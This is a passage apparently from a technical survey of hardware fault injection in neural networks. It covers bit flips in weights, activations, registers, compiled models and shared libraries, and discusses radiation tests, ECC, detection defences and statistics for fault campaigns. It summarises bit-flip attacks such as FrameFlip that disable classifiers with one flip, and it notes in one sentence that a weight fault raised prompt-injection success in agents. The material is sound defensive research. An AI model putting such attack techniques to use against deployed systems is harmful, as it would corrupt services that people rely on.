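The researchers compared each layer's activations with those of the fault-free run to identify which component a fault had disturbed. Errors in the final layer, which scores every possible next token, were the most likely to change the text, and no later layer can mask them. They changed the text in more than 18% of cases in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with roughly 3% to 6% for errors in the attention and feed-forward components in the tested models.

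Errors that arose in a normalisation step changed the text in less than 2% of cases. *ReaLM* found that normalisation spreads errors, but those errors were very large and came from the preceding matrix product. Random register faults usually cause much smaller errors.

The results also varied by task. On a maths problem from the GSM8K benchmark, some models still answered correctly in about 60% of runs with eight faults. On a passage from WikiText-2, GPT-2's share of correct runs fell from 68.6% to below 10%. Because a single summary can take trillions of instructions, the researchers used only one example per task, so the differences may come from the examples rather than the tasks. GPT-2 solves only about 1% of GSM8K problems without faults, so the problem chosen for it can't be typical.

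### Changes in a compiled network

A framework such as PyTorch reads a network's structure at run time. A deep-learning compiler instead turns the network into a standalone program, with the structure as machine code and the weights as data. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 16 such programs made with two widely used compilers, TVM and Glow.

On average, about 2% of the bits in the code were critical, with a range of 0.52% to 7.54%. For image classifiers, a bit was critical if flipping it reduced accuracy to random guessing. In tests on a computer with DDR4 memory, the researchers needed an average of 1.4 flips to ruin a classifier, and none of the 45 runs crashed. The classifiers were fairly simple, with ten classes each.

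Converting the weights to integers didn't help. The integer versions had a lower share of critical bits, but their code was longer, so each still had more than 10,000 critical bits. An integer format doesn't limit the effect of a wrong address or a skipped calculation.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't offer much protection either. About half of the critical bits in one program were also critical in programs with the same structure but different weights. An attacker who knows the structure can therefore look for critical bits in a copy with different weights.

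Chen and colleagues examined 60 single flips by hand to find out why they did so much damage. The table covers the 30 that were specific to one program.

| What broke | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | A condition always gives the same result, so every thread skips its share of the work | 14 |
| Data flow | All threads write their results to the same place | 13 |
| Data alignment | The program stores numbers two bytes too far along, and later reads the mixed-up halves as huge values | 2 |
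| Instruction alignment | Padding between instructions becomes part of an instruction, and a register never receives its data | 1 |

In 27 of the 30 cases, the bit flip disrupted a whole block of calculations. Such a flip produces thousands of wrong activations, so a campaign that changes one activation per run can't reproduce it.

### Changes in a shared library

Networks that run in a framework are also exposed, because frameworks use a shared library for much of their arithmetic. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FrameFlip, an attack that flips one bit to reverse a branch in one such library, OpenBLAS. A single flip reduced several image classifiers to guessing. The same bits worked almost equally well on all of them, and the attacker didn't need to know anything about the network. Retraining the network doesn't help, because the fault isn't in the weights.

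The attack relies on programs loading one shared copy of the library, as they commonly do, so that a flip in that copy affects all of them. It fails if the developer builds each program with its own copy, although a flip in a program's own code can be just as harmful.

Random flips in a library are much less likely to do harm. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a compiled copy of OpenBLAS, one at a time, and ran an image classifier after each change. Only 85 changes lowered its accuracy, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout. These make up 0.15% of the total, far below the 2% that Chen and colleagues found in compiled networks, even though Chen and colleagues used a stricter criterion. The two studies changed different things, but much of the gap probably comes from unused code. A general library contains many routines that a particular network never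 calls, while a compiled network contains little besides its own calculations.

### Why weight protections miss these faults

A fault in the code leaves the weights unchanged, so a checksum over the weights still matches and range limits on them have nothing to correct. Chen and colleagues considered five existing defences against their attack, including integer weights and several methods that detect altered weights, and concluded that none would even partly stop it.

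Comparing the network's answers with those of a second model could reveal a code fault, but only if the second model doesn't use the same damaged library. The checking code can also be corrupted, and in a compiled network it is part of the same program as the code it protects.

### Reporting a fault whose location is unknown

With a physical disturbance, the tester often can't tell whether it hit the weights, the code or something else. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, faced this problem with a commercial accelerator that plugs into a USB port. Its maker doesn't publish the layout of the chip, and the researchers had no way to read its memory. They fired single electromagnetic pulses at it and sorted the results by what they could observe:

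- Unchanged: accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal.
- Small change: accuracy changed by between 1 and 50 points.
- Lasting collapse: accuracy fell by more than 50 points and stayed low until they reloaded the model.
- Device failure: the accelerator stopped responding or reported an error and needed a power cycle.

The table shows the results at one sensitive spot. Each row covers 256 pulses, and the model processed 512 images after or around each pulse. The pulse came either one second after inference started or one second before, when the model was loaded but idle.

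| Network and timing | Unchanged | Small change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

How long a fault lasts and what ends it help locate it. Reloading the model fixed every lasting collapse, so the chip itself wasn't damaged. An idle device has no calculation in progress to disturb, so pulses sent to an idle device must have changed something in storage. The remaining candidates are the weights, the compiled instructions, and settings that the accelerator loads with the model and doesn't refresh.

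The outputs narrowed down the fault's location only slightly. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs of 22 collapses. In 12 of them, the class scores reached the highest value the device can represent and the network assigned every image to the same class, much like the accelerator that kept outputting "bird" under a proton beam. In the other 10, the scores looked normal but favoured too few classes. Either pattern could come from more than one of the three candidates, so the researchers left the location open. Calling these results "weight faults" would have overstated the evidence and might have led readers to protect only the weights.

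Device failures should be reported with the other results. Among completed trials, 58% gave a wrong result for VGG-11, compared with 41% for ResNet-50. As a share of all 256 trials, the figures are 35% and 34%. VGG-11 looks much worse by the first measure mainly because more of its trials ended in device failure and were excluded.

The choice of location matters even more. Lasting collapses occurred in 18% to 31% of the trials in the table, but the researchers had picked this spot because it was sensitive. When they fired at 2,750 random positions on an idle device, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. Neither figure measures how often the accelerator fails in normal use. The researchers also tested only one device and didn't run an equally long series without pulses to rule out other causes.

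The number of test images also limits what a tester can detect. With 64 images, one changed answer moves accuracy by 1.6 points, which is enough to count as a small change under these definitions. With 512 images, six answers must change before the result counts as a small change.

### Running the calculation twice

The most direct protection against a wrong execution is to repeat the calculation and compare the results. A program can do this for single instructions by using separate registers for the two calculations. If a laser pulse makes the processor skip the jump in one of two ReLU calculations, the results might be 0 and 0.75, and the program can report an error. Repeating the calculation roughly doubles the work for the protected instructions. The protection also fails if the attacker can disturb both calculations or skip the comparison, which is realistic given how reliably lasers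 can inject faults.

Repeating a whole inference on the same device catches brief faults but not lasting ones, because damaged weights or code produce the same wrong answer both times. Kučerák and colleagues therefore recommend separate accelerators, with two to detect a disagreement and three to override a faulty one by majority vote. Two programs on one server aren't independent if they load the same copy of a library, since damage to it affects both. If fault-free runs don't match exactly, the tester also has to allow for normal differences.

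A less demanding method is to run a reference image from time to time and compare the answer with a stored one. This doesn't require access to the accelerator's memory. In the collapses with normal-looking scores, the damaged network still gave the same answer as the intact one on about 23% of images, so checking a single reference image would miss roughly one such collapse in four. With three images, the chance of missing it falls to about 1%, provided the results are independent. Comparing the scores as well as the winning class would catch more. The method is poor at finding small changes, which sometimes affected only one or two of the 512 images.

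A single check when the model loads isn't enough, because the pulses also corrupted models that were already loaded and idle.

### Checking the code

Program code normally doesn't change while it runs, so software can check it with a hash, as it can with weights. The code is also much smaller than the weights, so frequent checks would take little computation. One compiled ResNet-50 in Chen and colleagues' study has about 39 KB of machine code, while its weights take up tens of megabytes. The checking program should run separately from the code it checks, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

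A check for altered library code has to cover the copy in memory that the processor is using. According to Li and colleagues, the operating system doesn't detect the change made by a FrameFlip attack and keeps giving programs the altered copy until the machine restarts, so reloading the model doesn't remove the fault. On Linux, an ordinary read of the library file normally uses the same copy in memory, so hashing the file can reveal the fault, but only on the affected machine.

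A hash check finds changed code but not a skipped instruction or a corrupted register. Control-flow checks could detect some of those faults by testing whether the program follows a permitted path. Chen and colleagues suggest control-flow and data-flow checks for compiled networks but consider their design an open problem.

Yan and colleagues knew of only one earlier defence for compiled networks, BitShield. It monitors gradients while the network runs, stops if they leave their normal range, and uses a checksum to protect its own code. It doesn't work on networks with integer weights, because it can't calculate gradients for them. They found no earlier defence for shared libraries. Their own system, ObfusBFA, also covers libraries, but it ignores bits that only cause a crash, so an operator who mainly wants to keep a service running would still need error-correcting memory and a watchdog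 that restarts the machine.

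## Comparing results from different targets

Failure rates for weights, activations and registers usually come from different studies, which use different networks, fault models and definitions of failure. A gap between two such rates may therefore have little to do with which target was corrupted. The most useful evidence comes from the few studies that corrupted two targets in the same network on the same tasks.

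### Weights and activations in language models

Huang and colleagues made this comparison with their tool LLMFI. They tested three language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tasks. In each run, they flipped one random bit in a 16-bit weight or activation, and repeated the run ten times for every question. They also chose whether the fault appeared while the model read the prompt, while it produced the first token of its answer, or at a later step.

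The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on two of the tasks. In HumanEval the model writes a short program, and in ARC it answers multiple-choice questions.

| Task and moment of the fault | No fault | Activation fault | Weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, reading the prompt | 42.43% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| HumanEval, first token | 42.43% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| ARC, reading the prompt | 76.31% | 75.73% | 74.93% |
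| ARC, first token | 76.31% | 73.41% | 75.82% |
| ARC, later step | 76.31% | 76.22% | 76.31% |

Weight faults do more harm than activation faults in the first three rows but less in the fourth, mainly because of how long each fault lasts. A HumanEval answer can be 512 tokens long, and a wrong weight can affect all of them, while a wrong activation occurs in only one pass through the network. An ARC answer is a single letter, which the model gives in its first token. If a weight goes wrong at that point, the model has already processed the prompt with the correct weight, and the wrong weight has only one pass to change the answer. It can stay in memory after that without affecting the score.

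If duration were the only difference, the two faults would be about equally harmful at the first token, so something else must make the activation fault worse. The size of the error is likely one factor. In this 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small number by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes 655, and if it multiplies an input of 0.5, the sum changes by about 328. The same flip turns an activation of 0.5 into 32,768.

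The effect of an activation fault also depends on which token it hits. While the model reads the prompt, a random activation fault usually hits one of many prompt tokens. At the first-token step, the model processes only one token, so the fault always hits the calculation that produces the answer. Moving the fault from the prompt to the first-token step increased the drop in ARC score caused by activation faults from 0.58 to 2.90 points, but reduced the drop caused by weight faults from 1.38 to 0.49 points.

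The ranking also depends on the network's structure. Huang and colleagues repeated part of the test on a mixture-of-experts version of Phi, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, activation faults during the prompt lowered this version's accuracy from 85.81% to 83.75%, and weight faults lowered it to 84.31%. In the ordinary version of Phi, weight faults did more harm, reducing accuracy to 81.67%, compared with 82.71% for activation faults. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in the mixture-of-experts tests, so many of the flipped weights were not used to produce the answer.

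Flips placed directly in the key-value cache did less harm than flips in weights. On ARC, cache flips lowered accuracy by 0.23 points in the DeepSeek model and 0.78 points in Phi, while weight faults during the prompt lowered it by 1.29 and 1.38 points. Flips in keys and flips in values had similar effects, but the effect varied by layer. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with flips in layer 8 and 73.33% with flips in layer 9.

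ARC is an easy test for the cache, though, because the model needs only one token to answer. In a long answer, the model would reread the same wrong entry for every new token. The paper reports similar trends on tasks with longer answers but gives figures only for ARC. The cache also grows with the text, so a long conversation exposes more bits to faults.

The choice of protection also depends on the target. Huang and colleagues had the model compute its first token twice and compared the results. This caught 82.2% of the activation faults that would have lowered accuracy and delayed the first token by 3.37%. Like other repeated calculations on the same device, this check would miss most weight faults.

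### Two flips against one in video models

*On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (Coalson, Aahad et al., 2026) compares weight and activation faults in three models that generate two-second videos from written descriptions. These models start from random noise and run the same network many times, removing some noise at each step. An activation fault occurs in one step, while a wrong weight affects them all. The researchers generated 55,000 faulty videos per model for each kind of fault.

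Weight faults lowered the scores 2.4 to 8.6 times as much as activation faults. However, each weight fault flipped two bits, while each activation fault flipped one. Coalson and colleagues chose two flips for weights because ECC normally corrects one. This is reasonable for studying each target separately, but the ratio mixes the effect of the target with the effect of the second flip.

The language-model results give a rough idea of how much the second flip matters. Without a fault, Phi averaged 65.54% over the 13 tasks. One flip in a weight lowered that average by 1.57 points, and two flips lowered it by 3.62, or 2.3 times as much. If the same ratio holds for video models, the target accounts for a factor of about 1 to 3.7. At the lower end, a weight fault would be hardly worse than an activation fault with the same number of flips.

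Coalson and colleagues attribute the gap to persistence, although one of their results doesn't fit this explanation very well. An activation error in an early step has more steps in which to grow, so it should do more harm than a late one, but they found no such trend. Testing one-bit weight faults in the same models would show how much of the gap is due to the target.

### Neurons and weights in a driving simulator

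Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, found the opposite ranking. Their network steers a simulated car using images from a front camera. They used PyTorchFI to replace a weight or a neuron's output with a random number from a wide range. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

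| Fault | Range of the random number | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 96 of 120 |
| One weight | −1,000 to 1,000 | 16 of 20 |
| One weight | −10,000 to 10,000 | 16 of 20 |
| One neuron | −1,000 to 1,000 | 4 of 20 |
| One neuron | −10,000 to 10,000 | 0 of 20 |
| One neuron in each layer | −50 to 50 | 5 of 20 |
| One neuron in each layer | −100 to 100 | 0 of 20 |

The researchers injected faults at every step of the simulation, so the network had a wrong neuron in every frame. Activation faults are usually milder because they are brief, but these lasted for the whole simulation. A neuron that is wrong in every frame is a better model of a defective circuit than of a particle strike.

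The reason the weight faults did so little is less clear. Piazzesi and colleagues suggest that the network has a huge number of weights and doesn't use all of them for each input. But they injected faults into convolutional layers, where a single weight contributes to a whole output map. Their custom function for choosing weights may be part of the reason. It drew only from filters 0 to 60, a range they found by trial and error. The paper also describes the function's coordinates as those of the camera image, although a filter is only a few numbers wide. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that each injection changes a weight.

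The fault-free runs are also a doubtful reference. They used routes v1 and v2, while the tables for the faults list v3 and v4, with only five runs per route. The gap between 16 and 4 successes on the same routes is still too large to be chance, but it applies to arbitrary numbers of up to 1,000 and can't be converted into a result for bit flips.

The same study also tested four input attacks, which alter the camera image to mislead the network. The car completed between 0 and 97 of 120 runs, depending on the attack. These results don't show whether inputs are more vulnerable than weights, because most of the attacks searched for a harmful change to the image, while the faults in weights and neurons were random.

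### Why some tools find more crashes

Tensor-level tools can't corrupt addresses, so the program usually keeps running even when a tensor contains an absurd number. Most of the abnormal runs in the language-model tests with NVBitFI were crashes because that tool injects faults at the instruction level, where they can corrupt addresses. A low crash rate in a tensor-level study is therefore no evidence that the real system will keep running.

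Radiation tests confirm that crashes matter on GPUs. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues exposed two Nvidia GPUs running image networks to neutron beams. Crashes outnumbered silent errors in every configuration. The researchers think this is because the GPU must often synchronise with the host computer, and a fault during synchronisation can crash the program.

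ECC also changes the ratio of silent errors to crashes. In *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021), silent errors without ECC were on average 1.2 times as frequent as crashes on an older GPU and 4.1 times as frequent on a newer one. With ECC, crashes were 2.2 and 2.7 times as frequent as silent errors, because ECC prevents many silent errors but turns double bit flips into crashes. Even without ECC, the object detector YOLOv3 crashed 5.1 times as often as it gave silent errors on the older GPU, possibly because it moves so much data that a fault is more likely to corrupt a pointer.

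### Agreement with circuit simulation

A tester can check a software fault model against a simulation of the chip's registers and the logic between them, which is much more realistic but very slow. In their survey, Ruospo and colleagues cite about 25 minutes for one inference of a seven-layer network. They rate realism as low for software injection, medium to high for circuit simulation and very high for radiation tests.

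He, Balaprakash and Li (2020), in *FIdelity*, showed that software injection can come very close to a circuit simulation if it takes account of how the chip reuses each value. They worked out which outputs a flipped register bit would disturb in NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia:

| What the register holds | Share of registers | Outputs disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Input or weight before the on-chip buffer | 7.3% | All that use the value |
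| Input or weight after the buffer | 37.8% | Up to 16 |
| Partial sum or output | 37.9% | One |
| Signal that controls one calculation | 5.7% | One |
| Setting for the whole layer | 11.3% | Many or all |

FIdelity compared its software model with 60,000 injections in a circuit simulation, 10,028 of which had a visible effect. In all 8,262 cases that began in a data register, the model gave the same wrong outputs with the same values. In 138 cases that began in a local control register, it showed which output was wrong, but not its value. The remaining cases came from faults in settings for the whole layer, which FIdelity always counts as failures. This slightly overestimates failures, since about 9.5% of these faults were harmless.

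By this breakdown, a test that changes one activation at a time represents faults in fewer than half of the registers. For most of the others, the tester has to corrupt a group of outputs computed from the same wrong input or weight. The simulation also produced only 72 time-outs, or 0.7% of the visible effects. The balance between crashes and silent errors therefore depends on the type of chip as well as the tool, and crash rates from GPUs don't apply to this kind of accelerator.

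*Thales* (2022) calculates how likely a random register fault is to corrupt each variable that software can see. The calculated probabilities matched well with a simulation of one small layer that flipped every bit of every register in every clock cycle. The simulation needed 2.629 billion injections and about 216,000 processor hours, so checking a whole network this way is impractical.

Neither result necessarily applies to other designs. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, note that He and colleagues validated their method on an NVDLA-like chip, not on a systolic array, which is a grid of arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. Their own tool simulates the grid's circuit only for the small block of calculations that contains the fault, and runs the rest of the network in PyTorch. On average, this took 6% longer than pure software injection and was 569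 times faster than simulating the whole chip.

Such a small slowdown makes it hard to justify flipping single activations to imitate faults in a systolic array if the circuit design is available. But the tool leaves out the memory, the control processor and the connections between them, so it can't measure how often faults there crash the system.

### Agreement with radiation tests

A particle beam can hit any circuit on the chip, including those that software tools can't reach. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used beam tests to check instruction-level injection. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and one fault in the circuits that a group shares can corrupt all 32 results. When the GPUs multiplied matrices under the beam, most of the silent errors affected several numbers, often in a line or a rectangle. Injecting a single bit flip into an instruction's result always produced only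 one wrong number.

NVBitFI could already replace a single result with a random value, and the researchers extended it to replace the results of a whole group of threads with random values or zeros. They injected 2,000 faults of each type into YOLOv3 and counted an error as critical if it changed the detected objects. The combined faults caused 3.53 times as many critical errors as single bit flips with 16-bit numbers, and 8.66 times as many with 32-bit numbers. The combined results were close to those from the beam, so single bit flips would have made the detector look much safer than it was.

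The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers injected faults only while the network processed images that had already led to critical errors under the beam. These images were probably more sensitive to faults than average. The result also depends on the proportion of each fault type in the mix, since random values did far more harm than zeros or single bit flips.

On the older GPU, ECC for registers and caches reduced silent errors by only 14% to 22% and increased crashes by up to 30%. In YOLOv1, an earlier version of the detector, the share of silent errors that were critical rose from 8% to 61% with ECC on. Together, these figures would mean that ECC made critical errors about six times as frequent. ECC is unlikely to have caused such an increase, so the shares may be based on few events. It seems clear that ECC left faults in the arithmetic and scheduling circuits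 uncorrected. The tests covered only the GPU chip, so they didn't measure how well ECC protects weights in main memory.

Beam tests measure how often faults occur, while injection shows what each fault does. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) combines the two. It uses a beam to measure how particle strikes in unprotected circuits corrupt values that software can access, then injects those errors into running programs. For the general GPU programs it tested, either method alone could give wrong error rates and even wrong trends.

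### How many runs are enough?

If the number of possible faults is large, the sample-size formula used earlier for weights simplifies to

n = t² × p × (1 − p) / e²

With t = 1.96 (for 95% confidence) and p = 0.5 as before, a margin of error e of one percentage point requires 9,604 runs, and a margin of five points requires 384. The same numbers apply to weights, activations and registers because the size of the target no longer matters.

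Comparing two targets takes more runs than measuring one. If each rate has a margin of error of one percentage point, the difference between them has a margin of about 1.4 points. Reducing that margin to one point takes 19,208 runs per target.

Testing both targets on the same problems makes a difference between them easier to detect. HumanEval has 164 problems, so ten runs on each of three models make 4,920 runs per target. Activation faults made the program incorrect in at least 110 runs where the fault-free answer was correct, and weight faults did so in at least 206, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two sets of runs were treated as separate samples, the difference between the 40.18% and 38.23% in the first row of the language-model table would be about as large as the margin of error.

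The n in the formula is the number of independent faults. An experiment that flips 100 weights, one at a time, and runs 1,000 images through each damaged network has an n of 100, not 100,000.

A margin of one point is useless if the true failure rate is 0.1%. When a campaign produces no failures at all, it is better to calculate the highest rate that could plausibly have gone unnoticed. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

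(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 9,604 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about one in 3,200. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. For very small samples, the exact equation is better than the shortcut of dividing three by the number of runs. On one route in the driving simulator, all five runs with a faulty weight succeeded, which still allows a failure rate of up to 45%.

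### From a failure rate to a risk

The share of injected faults that do harm isn't a risk, because it doesn't include how often faults occur. The missing factors are simple to add:

harmful faults per billion hours = raw fault rate × bits exposed × share of faults that do harm

He and colleagues use a more detailed version that leaves out idle registers and weights each layer by its running time. They assume 600 raw faults per megabyte per billion hours. For NVDLA's unprotected registers, this gives more than 9.5 failures per billion hours, well above the 0.2 they consider acceptable for this part of a car's electronics.

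The next table compares weights in main memory with processor registers. All its figures are invented to show the method. "Harm" means a wrong answer with no error message. ECC covers only the main memory.

| Invented example | Weights | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw faults per million bits in a billion hours | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bits exposed | 16,000 million | 200 million |
| Faults per billion hours | 1,600 | 200 |
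| Share that do harm | 2% | 10% |
| **Harmful faults without ECC** | **32** | **20** |
| Faults that remain with ECC | 1.6 | 200 |
| Share of these that do harm | 4% | 10% |
| **Harmful faults with ECC** | **0.06** | **20** |

A random register fault is five times as likely to do harm as a random weight fault. Without ECC, the weights are still the greater risk because there are many more weights than registers. With ECC, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the registers. The weights then account for 4% of the harm because a weight fault needs at least two bit flips to get past the ECC.

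An injection campaign on the weights would give the same failure rate on both machines, because the tester injects the fault after the point where ECC would have corrected it. The raw fault rate deserves as much care as the injections, because halving the memory's rate in this example from 0.1 to 0.05 raw faults per million bits would make the registers the greater risk even without ECC.

The table counts faults, and a single fault can cause more than one wrong answer. A register fault usually corrupts one answer, but a flipped weight stays in use until the operator reloads the model. With daily reloads, that is 12 hours on average, or 43,200 requests at one request per second.

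The calculation also leaves out defective processors. ByteDance's detector confirmed incidents at a rate of about 500 per billion GPU hours. In a data centre with a similar rate, defective chips would matter far more than either column of the table.

### Errors to look for in a study

A weak baseline can hide the effect of faults, because a model that is mostly guessing has few correct answers to lose. Huang and colleagues saw this on two multilingual tests. On MMMLU, the models averaged only 43.63% without faults, and activation and weight faults at the first token gave almost the same accuracy (43.14% and 43.19%). On ARC, the same comparison showed a clear gap. Counting the answers that differ from the fault-free run is more sensitive in such cases, because it also includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

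Mixed fault models are easy to miss when a study describes its faults only as "memory" and "computation" faults. Readers can spot them by checking how many bits each fault flips, how long it lasts and what counts as harm, and the same checks apply when comparing studies. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit at the first token and found that activation faults did the most harm in the last three or four blocks of a language model. *ReaLM* flipped a high bit at various error rates and found earlier layers somewhat more vulnerable. Because the faults differed, both results can be correct, but neither gives a general ranking of layers.

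Averages can hide rare but severe faults. With activation faults during the prompt, Phi lost 1.29 points on BoolQ on average. When the flip hit the top exponent bit, accuracy fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, which would lower the average by

(84.00 − 62.79) / 16 = 1.33 points

So this single bit position could account for the whole loss. This estimate is rough. Accuracy for some other positions was as high as 92.89%, well above the fault-free result, which suggests that the figures for individual bits are noisy.

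The video models show the same pattern. In one of them, faults lowered the individual scores by 46.3% on average if the highest flipped bit was the top exponent bit, and by at most 3.4% otherwise. The overall score of the three models fell by no more than 3.7%, partly because this score weights visual quality four times as heavily as whether the video matches the description. The researchers looked at 150 videos for each type of fault and found noticeable changes in 28% of those with weight faults and 7% of those with activation faults. Some contained new objects, and others had turned into static.

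An average can also hide the importance of timing. In one maths problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the answer. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but dropped by up to 10% at two of them. DriveFI found hazards in driving software that faults injected at random times had missed. In the agent tests, a single weight fault made prompt injection much more successful, but the average results hid this. A study should therefore report the share of runs with severe damage and describe the worst cases, including the bit, location and time of each fault, so that others can reproduce them.
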